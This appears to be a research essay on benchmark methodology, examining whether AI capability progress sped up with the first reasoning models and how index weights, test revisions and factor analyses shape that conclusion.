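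The evidence does not settle whether writing ability improved smoothly or jumped in September 2024. A large jump is unlikely, because reasoning itself did little for writing in Qwen3 and R1. But only scores from 2023 and 2024, given by the same judges on the same prompts, could establish that progress was smooth.

### Vision

In the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), a model sees a picture of a ball above several ramps and must predict which of three buckets the ball will fall into. According to Epoch AI's *VPCT*, the test has 100 such pictures, and three volunteers each got all of them right. Random guessing would score about 33%. With 100 pictures and a single run, a score near that level has a standard error of about 5 points.

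The test requires several steps of reasoning because the ball may bounce from ramp to ramp. If reasoning training helped with such tests in general, o1 should have done well here. It scored 37% in December 2024, slightly less than GPT-4o's 40% a month earlier, and neither result is clearly better than guessing. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 45% in February 2025. Scores rose markedly only in April, when o3 scored 52% and o4-mini 58%. GPT-5 reached 66% in August.

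Reasoning training was not enough to produce that rise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which can both reason before answering, scored between 33% and 38%, no better than chance. Yet Opus 4 scored 59% on SimpleBench, above o3 and GPT-5. A likely explanation is that these models did not see the ramps' positions accurately enough, so even careful reasoning started from wrong information. METR gives a similar explanation for weak performance in operating computers by sight.

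The VPCT prompt could also have narrowed the gap between model types. It tells every model to think step by step and lists six things to consider, from the ball's starting position to its elasticity, so ordinary models wrote out some reasoning too. But this can hardly explain why o1 had no advantage at all.

Near the level of chance, a model could become considerably better at seeing or reasoning without getting many more pictures right, so the flat scores of 2024 are not evidence of steady progress. VPCT, the visual physics test, has only one score from before September 2024, GPT-4o mini's 34%, so its earlier trend is unknown. With guesses removed, o1's score is only about 6%, too low for the test to affect the ECI much, so the lack of improvement on VPCT with o1 did little to reduce the index's jump.

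By contrast, o1 clearly outscored GPT-4o on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, although many of the questions depend more on subject knowledge than on tracing movement. Some of that gain could have come from the text. Artificial Analysis says the newer MMMU-Pro removes shortcuts and guessing strategies, which suggests that models could sometimes answer the original questions without fully using the image. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* raises a related concern about QuantiPhy, a test of physical quantities in visual scenes. Its senior researcher, Ehsan Adeli, says that models rely heavily on memorised facts instead of reasoning from what they are shown.

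It is therefore unproven that scores jumped on multi-step vision tests but not on simple recognition tests. Scores did not jump on the multi-step test with the best-dated results when o1 arrived, but they did on a test that mixes images with academic knowledge. A fair comparison would also need a recognition test with scores from 2023 onwards that were neither near chance nor near the maximum.

Chart-reading scores, for example, jumped more than a year after the first reasoning model. OpenAI reports that the score on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts, rose from 80.3% with GPT-5.1 to 88.7% with GPT-5.2, a gain of 0.66 logits between models released about four weeks apart. Both models could run Python code, so the result measures vision and tool use together.

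There is even less evidence for video, since METR's rough time horizons for it cannot show whether progress sped up, slowed down or continued at the same pace in 2024.

### Faster gains after September 2025

Some of the largest gains in these subjects came in the second year after o1-preview. On SimpleBench, the record was 62% in June 2025 and had not changed when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* page now lists a best score of 95%. That is a rise of about 2.5 logits, compared with 1.4 in the year to June 2025. On VPCT, a compilation on Hugging Face lists 86.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. GPT-5 had scored 66% three months earlier. GPT-5.2, released a month after Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76%, so results varied widely even among leading developers.

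The record for recall also rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified with 55.3% in September 2025, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 94%. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a collection of published results, lists intermediate scores on the original SimpleQA questions of 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The instruction to guess cannot explain much of the rise, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already attempted 98.9% of the questions.

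Leaked answers could explain some of it. Google published the questions, and Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on them. The other leading models' scores may be sound, but a test of memory is especially vulnerable to leaks because a model can score well by memorising the answers. Leaks are also a concern for SimpleBench and VPCT, though a smaller one.

If most of these gains are real, performance on knowledge, common sense and visual physics improved faster from late 2025 than when the first reasoning models appeared. METR found faster progress at Anthropic from about the same time, on tests weighted towards tasks that are easy to check. An index centred on knowledge and vision could then also show an acceleration, but about a year later than one centred on mathematics and code.

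## Indices with published weights

If progress sped up at different times in different subjects, the subjects' weights partly determine when an index accelerates. Artificial Analysis and LiveBench, a test with six categories, publish their weights, so readers can recalculate the results with different ones.

### Revisions of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index eight times between August 2025 and October 2026. The table combines Artificial Analysis's version history and announcements. The grouping for version 4.0 comes from Vyas, who publishes his own composite ranking. HLE stands for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

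| Version | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science and mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | none | LiveCodeBench, SciCode | MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond, HLE | MMLU-Pro |
| 3.0, September 2025 | τ²-Bench Telecom | LiveCodeBench, SciCode, Terminal-Bench Hard | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, HLE | MMLU-Pro, IFBench, AA-LCR |
| 4.0, January 2026 | 25%: GDPval-AA, τ²-Bench Telecom | 25%: Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode | 25%: HLE, GPQA Diamond, CritPt | 25%: AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR, IFBench |
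| 4.1, June 2026 | 34%: GDPval-AA v2 20, τ³-Banking 14 | 24%: Terminal-Bench 2.1 16, SciCode 8 | 24%: HLE 12, GPQA Diamond 6, CritPt 6 | 18%: AA-Omniscience 12, AA-LCR 6 |
| 4.2, September 2026 | 30%: AA-Briefcase 15, GDPval-AA v2 10, τ³-Banking 5 | 20%: Terminal-Bench 2.1 10, SciCode 10 | 20%: HLE 10, CritPt 10 | 30%: AA-Omniscience 15, GDP.pdf 10, AA-LCR 5 |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 30%: AA-Briefcase 15, GDPval-AA v2 10, AutomationBench-AA 5 | 20%: Terminal-Bench 4.0 10, SciCode 10 | 20%: HLE 10, CritPt 10 | 30%: AA-Omniscience 15, GDP.pdf 10, AA-LCR 5 |
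| 5.0, October 2026 | 25%: AA-Briefcase 15, AutomationBench-AA 5, GDP.pdf 5 | 25%: FrontierCode 2.0 15, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10 | 25%: Terminal-Bench-Science 15, CritPt v2 10 | 25%: AA-Omniscience 15, HLE-Diamond 10 |

The version history gives no weights for 2025, so the first two rows only sort the tests under the later headings. The row for version 2.0 comes from undoing the later changes and assumes that MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench were already in the index, which is unclear from the history.

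In August 2025 Artificial Analysis replaced its two mathematics tests with the 2025 AIME and added IFBench and AA-LCR, which has questions on roughly 100,000 tokens of documents. Version 3.0 added tests of work in a computer terminal and simulated customer support. Version 4.0 removed the AIME, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, which VentureBeat says AI companies have long cited in their marketing. It added GDPval-AA (office tasks), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and avoiding wrong answers) and CritPt (research-level physics).

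No later version has a test of mathematics alone, although HLE includes mathematics questions. Rapid growth in this index during 2026 therefore can't come mainly from competition mathematics, whereas in early 2025 it could have.

The later revisions favoured longer and more practical work. Version 4.1 gave agent tasks about a third of the weight. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and added AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long professional documents. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make it harder for developers to game the index. Version 5.0 added FrontierCode, in which models change real open-source software. By then, 13 months after version 3.0, all ten of that version's tests had been removed, although the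 index still included newer versions of Terminal-Bench and HLE.

The grading has also changed. All ten tests in version 3.0 had definite answers or outcomes. In version 5.0, AI judges do at least part of the grading for AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and GDP.pdf, which together carry 35% of the weight. These judges apply detailed criteria or compare two pieces of work. The index therefore depends less on verifiable tasks than it did in 2025, though tests graded by programs alone still make up 40% of it.

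HLE may exaggerate progress since 2024, because its makers chose questions partly by testing them on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Artificial Analysis therefore discourages using HLE to compare those models with later ones. The test had 10% to 12% of the weight in its index for much of 2026.

Even a published weight doesn't fully determine how much a test counts. AA-Briefcase produces ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (rating − 500) / 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points becomes 5 percentage points on the test and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points at the same weight.

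### The same model under two versions

Many models have scores under two versions of the index. In the table, the version 3.0 scores come from Aigazine, a news site, and the first three version 4.0 scores come from The Decoder. The other version 4.0 scores come from a copy of the ranking dated 31 May 2026, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. Artificial Analysis published the rest in its June announcement, in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and in its announcement of version 4.3.

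| Model | Versions | Older score | Newer score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.0 to 4.1 | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
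| Claude Fable 5 | 4.1 to 4.3 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1 to 4.3 | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 4.1 to 4.3 | 42 | 26 | −16 |

A chart that joined these versions would show the best models getting much worse in January 2026. Adding a constant to the newer scores would not fix this, because scores dropped by different amounts for different models. Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 4 points on version 4.0 and by 10 on version 4.1. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Opus 4.5 by 3 points on version 3.0 and trailed it by 1 on version 4.0.

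Claude Fable 5's score of 60 on version 4.1 can be converted to the version 4.0 scale by adding back the points another model lost in the revision. Opus 4.8 lost 5 points, which gives an estimate of 65 for Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 11, which gives 71. Fable 5's estimated gain over Opus 4.8, the previous leader, is then either 4 points or 10. The first estimate is more plausible because Opus 4.8 is closer to Fable 5 in ability, but confirming it would require running Fable 5 on the retired tests.

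Smaller revisions to an index can also change the gap between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2 and 6 points higher on version 4.3, which kept the same category weights but replaced tests that made up 15% of the total weight. Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench and Sol scored 39.9%, so this test contributed 0.10 × 19.2 = 1.9 of the 6 points. Because of rounding, the exact change in the gap is uncertain. New grading software can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight rise in scores after it upgraded the models that mark the answers.

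The index may still be a good guide to the current ranking. But measuring the effect of the first reasoning models requires scores on the same version for models released before and after September 2024. Version 1 was still in use when o1-preview came out, and Artificial Analysis replaced it five months later.

### How LiveBench works

LiveBench is better suited to such a comparison because its makers published the category scores of 40 models from a single release. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, describe 18 tasks in six categories:

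- Mathematics has altered competition problems, olympiad proofs with missing equations to put in order, and generated exercises.
- Coding has programming-contest problems and partly written solutions to complete.
- Reasoning has logic puzzles and questions about shapes.
- Language has word-grouping puzzles, typing errors to correct, and shuffled film plots to put in order.
- Instruction following has four kinds of writing task based on news articles, marked only on whether the answer obeys rules such as a word limit.
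- Data analysis has tables to convert, join and label.

A program marks every answer. A task's score is the average over its questions, a category's score is the average over its tasks, and the overall score is the plain average of the six categories. Each of the two coding tasks therefore counts for 8.3% of the overall score, and each of the four instruction tasks counts for 4.2%.

To limit the chance that models have seen the questions in training, LiveBench's makers planned to replace about a sixth of them at each update, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep the new questions private for a month. The first two updates hardly changed the ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.997, but average scores fell by about 1.2%. LiveBench scores from different releases therefore have the same problem as the Artificial Analysis index, though the early changes were much smaller.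 Over several years, steadily adding harder questions could hide a good deal of progress.

### Recalculating the lead of o1-preview

The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best non-reasoning model in the release when o1-preview appeared. The table also includes o1-mini and the August version of GPT-4o. All scores are percentages on the same set of questions.

| Category | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | o1-preview | o1-preview minus Sonnet |
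|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.2 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 62.9 | +9.6 |
| Coding | 51.4 | 60.8 | 48.1 | 50.8 | −10.0 |
| Reasoning | 53.9 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 67.4 | +10.2 |
| Language | 47.6 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 68.7 | +15.5 |
| Instruction following | 68.6 | 68.0 | 65.4 | 74.6 | +6.6 |
| Data analysis | 52.9 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 64.0 | +7.3 |

With equal weights, o1-preview's lead over Sonnet is the average of the last column:

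(9.6 − 10.0 + 10.2 + 15.5 + 6.6 + 7.3) / 6 = 6.5 points.

If mathematics and coding get 75% of the weight, each has 37.5% and each of the other four categories has 6.25%:

0.375 × (9.6 − 10.0) + 0.0625 × (10.2 + 15.5 + 6.6 + 7.3) = −0.15 + 2.48 = 2.3 points.

If language and instruction following get the 75% instead:

0.375 × (15.5 + 6.6) + 0.0625 × (9.6 − 10.0 + 10.2 + 7.3) = 8.29 + 1.07 = 9.4 points.

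The lead is four times as large under the third mix as under the second. The direction is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning training mostly helped in mathematics and code. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these gaps:

| Comparison | Equal weights | Mathematics and coding 75% | Language and instructions 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview minus Sonnet | +6.5 | +2.3 | +9.4 |
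| o1-preview minus GPT-4o | +11.0 | +8.5 | +12.6 |
| o1-mini minus Sonnet | −1.5 | −2.7 | −5.2 |
| o1-mini minus GPT-4o | +2.9 | +3.5 | −2.0 |

o1-mini follows the expected pattern when compared with GPT-4o, and the weights determine which of the two scores higher. An index weighted towards mathematics and coding therefore doesn't always enlarge the gain from a reasoning model. The effect depends on the model and on what the category contains.

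A model's coding score depends on which coding tasks an index includes. According to White and colleagues, o1-mini did better than Sonnet at writing whole programs, while Sonnet was better at completing partly written ones. An index that used only whole-program tasks would have given reasoning models a higher coding score. Shifting weight from mathematics to coding also changes whether o1-preview or Sonnet leads. o1-preview leads by 8.7 points when mathematics has 75% of the weight and every other category has 5%, but trails by 5.0 points when coding has the 75% instead.

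The language category also covers less than its name suggests. Sorting words into hidden groups and putting a plot in order both require a model to test possibilities, and both have a correct answer. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't score open-ended requests such as writing a travel guide. The 15.5-point gain is good evidence that reasoning models improved at language puzzles, but very little evidence about how well they write prose.

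Each task has only 40 to 100 questions, so the category scores are noisy. A category with 150 right-or-wrong questions would have a standard error of about 4 points for scores near 50%. The 0.6-point difference between o1-preview and GPT-4o in coding is well within that error, and the 10-point deficit against Sonnet is uncertain. Step-by-step prompts probably also reduced the reasoning models' lead.

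### From one gap to a trend

Showing an acceleration requires at least two gains to compare. The same release includes an older model, the GPT-4 Turbo preview of 25 January 2024, so the table compares the gain from that model to Sonnet in June with the gain from Sonnet to o1-preview in September.

| Mix | January to June | Per month | June to September | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 13.4 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
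| Mathematics and coding 75% | 17.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Language and instructions 75% | 12.8 | 2.6 | 9.4 | 3.4 |

Progress sped up under the last mix and slowed down under the other two, so the weights alone can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. This doesn't show which happened over the long run, because the result depends on three models and the second period lasts only 12 weeks. The release includes models up to late November 2024, and none of them beat o1-preview under any of the three mixes. If the second period runs until then, progress slows under all three.

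A real test would have to give the same questions to models from 2023 to 2026. LiveBench was not designed for this, since its makers keep only 40 to 50 models on the list and replace the questions. Researchers could still run this test with the published questions from one release, provided the newest models had not trained on them.

### Choosing the weights

Artificial Analysis is confident that its index is a more useful summary of language models than any other metric. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what the reader wants to use the index for.

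One common approach is to weight tests by economic use. According to Vyas, the Vals AI Index weights sectors by their contribution to the US economy, about $2 trillion for finance and $360 billion for law, so finance counts about 5.6 times as much. For single professions, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* instead weights abilities by how often they appear in real tasks. In its finance and accounting index, multi-step work with tools gets 30% of the weight and business knowledge gets 25%.

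Economic weights come from data that others can check, and they suit a company deciding which model to buy, but setting them still involves choices. The size of a sector is a poor measure of how much of its work an AI model could do, and counting tasks gives a routine email the same weight as a rare decision that could ruin the firm. Economic weights would also give almost no weight to competition mathematics, the subject in which R1 gained most over V3. That is sensible for forecasting office automation, but less so for studying whether AI can do mathematical research.

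Another proposal is to give harder tests more weight, since easy ones no longer separate the best models. This would make little difference in LiveBench, because its makers aimed for similar difficulty across tasks. Weighting each category in proportion to Sonnet's error rate raises o1-preview's lead from 6.5 points to 7.0. The effect would be larger in an index that combined school arithmetic with research problems, where favouring the hardest tests could make later gains look sudden, as they did on the mock AIME exam.

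Critics of all these schemes are right that every weighting is a value judgement. Equal weights are too, because they depend on how the makers divide the subjects. White and colleagues found that scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning rise and fall together. If they had merged these three into one category and given each of the resulting four categories 25%, o1-preview's lead over Sonnet on the same questions would have been 8.2 points instead of 6.5.

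The choice of weights can also greatly affect a single model's score. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of AI models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general tests on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, with an official total of 26.0. The model would score 21.0 if coding and science together had 75% of the weight, and 31.1 if knowledge work and general tests did.

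But a value judgement about weights can change a result only as far as the category scores allow. In LiveBench, o1-preview beats Sonnet in every category except coding. If the other five categories share the remaining weight equally, o1-preview stays ahead until coding makes up about half of the index. People who disagree about the right weights can still agree on where the ranking changes, so index makers should publish that point and the category scores along with the total.

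## Measuring several abilities instead of one

If all subjects improved at the same pace, the weights in an index would hardly matter, because every mix would show the same trend. AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason for condensing many tests into one number. But the usual statistics measure whether two tests rank models alike, and the rankings can match even if progress sped up on only one of the tests.

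### How closely the tests agree

Epoch AI compared benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. It kept 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for every pair, and sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Its account gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and swaps the two medians in another, but only this order fits its conclusion that agreement is nearly as high between categories as within them.)

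Some of these correlations are quite uncertain. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree that well about 12% of the time.

Release dates are a bigger problem. METR's time horizons include models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test. As Epoch AI points out, tests covering models from many years therefore tend to correlate highly with each other. A test such as Fiction.LiveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, could correlate less with the others.

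*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tried to remove the effect of release dates from the correlations between tests. It used 19 models with scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval. It fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and correlated the deviations from those lines. All ten correlations were positive, with an average of 0.71. The paper compares this with an average of 0.82 without this adjustment, but that figure seems to come from a different set of eight tests. Its other results imply an unadjusted average of about 0.87 for these five. Release dates therefore account for part of the correlation, but a model that is above the trend for its release date in one subject is usually above it in the others too.

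### The same ranking with different trends

In the invented scores below, a new model comes out every half-year and takes both tests.

| Half-year | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | 108 | 108 |
| 4 | 124 | 112 |
| 5 | 132 | 116 |
| 6 | 140 | 120 |

Both tests put the six models in the same order, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. The ordinary correlation, which takes the distances between scores into account, is still 0.98. Yet the mathematics score jumps by 16 points in the fourth half-year and then grows at twice its old rate, while the knowledge score rises by 4 points every half-year.

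An index with three-quarters of its weight on mathematics would gain 13 points in the fourth half-year, and one with a quarter would gain 7. The mix of subjects can therefore affect the size of a jump even when high correlations show that it has little effect on which model comes first.

### "Claudiness"

Principal components analysis first finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is called the first component. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In the example above, the first component explains 99% of the variation in the two tests (after rescaling them to equal variance), although only one of them jumped.

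Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) applies this analysis to the data behind the ECI. It uses benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimates each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with the highest at 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, followed by 0.29 for the coding test Aider Polyglot, and the lowest at 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier.

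Burnham calls this component "general capability", but it too reflects a particular mix of subjects. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each test's squared weight is its share of the component. The mathematics tests he lists make up about 18% and the coding tests about 31%, if WeirdML and CadEval count as coding. About half of the component therefore comes from the two subjects that reasoning training favoured.

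To judge whether a component was more than noise, Burnham compared its size with that of components found in random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline. These are its largest weights:

| Test | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Agent tasks | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Agent tasks | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Agent tasks | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Agent tasks | +0.33 |
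| VideoMME | Video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | −0.26 |

A colleague recognised this profile as Claude's, so it was named "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five were the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4o, so this component does not separate reasoning models from ordinary ones. Burnham's analysis therefore gives no sign of a separate "reasoning" ability. The jump could still be uneven, because the first component can include an uneven jump, as it does in the invented scores.

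Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. A single ability may underlie all the others, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. He sees Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

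If reasoning training improved one underlying ability, most mixes of tests should show the 2024 jump. If it improved several abilities separately, the size of the jump depends on which of them the index measures. Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test that developers had not trained for also follow the general component. Outsiders can't easily find such a test because they don't know what the training data contained.

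### Other sets of tests

How much variance the first component explains depends a good deal on the tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance in 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, across 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for the first component and also keeps only one factor. But *Messier* (2026), which covers agent tests in five groups from programming to function calling, reports only 54.8% for 55 models, and it takes three components to reach 80%.

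The much larger collection in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fits both patterns. Of its 133 benchmarks, 131 correlate positively with the first component, while the second component separates benchmarks by subject. A split between reasoning and other abilities was also found before reasoning models existed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found one factor for reasoning and another for comprehension. The comprehension factor included several tests of knowledge.

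Krakauer's results seem to show that reasoning models weakened the correlation between scores in different subjects. On MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the following months and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards.

The last figure is very weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it rests on four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of roughly 60% on average. The best models were also close to the maximum score on some of these tests by then, which leaves less real variation for the tests to share. And the fall from 92% to 80% came before the first reasoning models.

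Krakauer also removed the first component from his five-test data to see which tests still moved together. In what was left, MATH and GPQA Diamond had a correlation of +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of +0.53. Most of the other correlations were negative, and he interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the first component is nearly an even average of the five tests, so removing it leaves remainders that add up to almost zero, which forces their correlations to average about −0.25. The observed average was −0.24. The correlations within the two pairs are more interesting, though they may reflect difficulty as much as subject, since scores on the easier GSM8K and HumanEval levelled off while scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still rising.

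### A version of the ECI with four abilities

Ho and colleagues suggested extending their method to measure several abilities as a next step. In late summer 2026, other researchers published a version that measures four. They did this partly to put people on the same scale as AI models, which is hard with a single number. Skilled people from other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing, but people find the pictures in VPCT easy. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on VPCT.

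The new version gives each model m four abilities θ and each benchmark b four positive loadings a, which set how much each ability counts. In outline, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where g is the score from guessing, d the benchmark's difficulty and σ the ECI's S-shaped function. Suppose a four-option test has a difficulty of 1, a loading of 1 on science and a loading of 0.5 on puzzles. A model with a science ability of 2 and a puzzle ability of 0 gets 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(1), or 80%. A model with 1 in science and 2 in puzzles gets the same score, because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

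The data alone were too sparse to determine the four abilities. The average test-taker had about six scores, and only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a result. Repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. All ten runs then produced the same axes, although four placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on one axis.

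The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it almost exclusively. For example, a benchmark with loadings of 0.1, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1 depends almost entirely on the second axis, so it helps define that axis.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Reported recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | No slowdown |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath | No slowdown |
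| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Possible acceleration with the latest releases |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ | Left out of the forecasts |

None of this shows whether any axis had a break around September 2024. The researchers plotted the record scores on each axis over time but did not report slopes before and after that date. Their forecasts use the rate of progress over the last year and a half, a period that began after o1's release. A break could not appear on the Legacy QA axis, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024.

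Two features of the method would also make a break hard to interpret. The method assumes that models improve with the time between releases. This favours steady progress, especially for models with few scores, so it could flatten a sudden jump. The second axis combines FrontierMath with tests of chemistry and biology knowledge, so a jump on that axis could come from faster progress in mathematics, in knowledge, or in both.

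The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single ability does. Some of this advantage must come from including people, whose strengths differ from those of AI models, so it is not a reliable guide to how many abilities are needed to describe the models alone.

### Tests that follow the models

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether any such scale can show acceleration. Showing that progress sped up requires a scale on which a point always means the same amount of improvement. Unlike temperature, AI capability has no such scale. The essay treats distances between models on the ECI as products of the index's assumptions, because the assumed S-curve determines how far apart two models are. Ho and colleagues, for instance, estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice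 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, although many people had found the later step less impressive.

Its author doesn't think replacing the S-curve with another standard curve would change the overall picture much. He is more concerned that the ECI assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, and that test-makers choose their tests in response to the models. A new test is useful only if it separates current and upcoming models, so test-makers look for tasks those models can partly do. From 2024 onwards, most new tests covered mathematics, coding and other multi-step reasoning. If these tests gave reasoning more weight in the ECI's scale, reasoning models would rise above the old trend partly because the scale had changed.

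As evidence, the author reports that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that keeps slopes small. Steeper slopes don't create an acceleration by themselves, because the fit allows for them, but they can if the fit underestimates them. If the true ratio were 2 and the fit used 1.5, it would exaggerate gains on the new tests by about a third relative to gains on the old ones. That would account for a substantial part of the ECI's bend, but less than half.

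The author calls this analysis far from conclusive and gives a simpler explanation for the slopes. Most results come from recent models, which score near the top of much easier tests and near the bottom of much harder ones, so there is little data for estimating the slopes of those tests.

According to the essay, METR's time horizons have a similar problem. About a quarter of METR's tasks, the easiest ones, are single steps of software work, and most of the others are longer tasks made up of many steps. Scores began to rise faster around when the best models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step improves from 90% to 95%. On a task of ten such steps in a row, its success rate rises from 35% to 60%. The gain is 0.75 logits on the single step and 1.02 on the long task, so steady progress on the steps would look about 1.4 times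 as fast on the long tasks.

If this is right, the 2024 accelerations in the ECI and the time horizon aren't independent evidence for each other, since both measures may have sped up when harder reasoning tasks began to dominate them. The author thinks the other two measures in Epoch AI's comparison also fit this account. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single test with a shallow slope. The mathematics index combines the older MATH Level 5 with newer tests with steeper slopes. But the WeirdML result may only reflect the shortage of early data, and Epoch AI estimated a separate slope for every question in the mathematics index, which should remove much of the distortion.

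### Whether harder work needs more reasoning

In the comments, the author objected to his own argument, suggesting that important real-world tasks may also depend more on reasoning as they get harder. If so, a scale that gives more weight to reasoning at the top would measure the abilities people care about, and the acceleration would be real even though the tests had changed.

The first step in separating these possibilities is to measure how much of the bend comes from the new tests. A reader proposed refitting the ECI so that each model's score comes only from tests that existed before the model did. That would remove the mock AIME exam and FrontierMath from o1-preview's score, since both appeared later. The author expected the bend to shrink only slightly, and said it would be much stronger evidence if the bend disappeared than if it remained. The refit would use fewer scores, so noise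 could also make the bend disappear.

Results on older tests make it unlikely that new tests explain the whole acceleration. MMLU, DROP, MGSM, GPQA and MATH all existed before 2024, and OpenAI's best scores on all five rose faster in logits after August 2024. Changing which tests an index includes cannot affect the trend on any one test. Several of these scores were close to the maximum, but GPQA still shows a modest speed-up after correcting for guessing. The new tests may therefore have enlarged an acceleration in the ECI that would have appeared without them.

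Testing the author's reply requires tasks that nobody chose with AI models in mind. Researchers could draw a random sample of real work in law, medicine, administration and software, have people rate the difficulty of each task, and give the tasks to pairs of models such as V3 and R1. If the reasoning model's lead grew with difficulty in most fields, a scale weighted towards reasoning would reflect real progress. If the lead stayed small outside problems that resemble mathematics and programming contests, the weighting would exaggerate progress.

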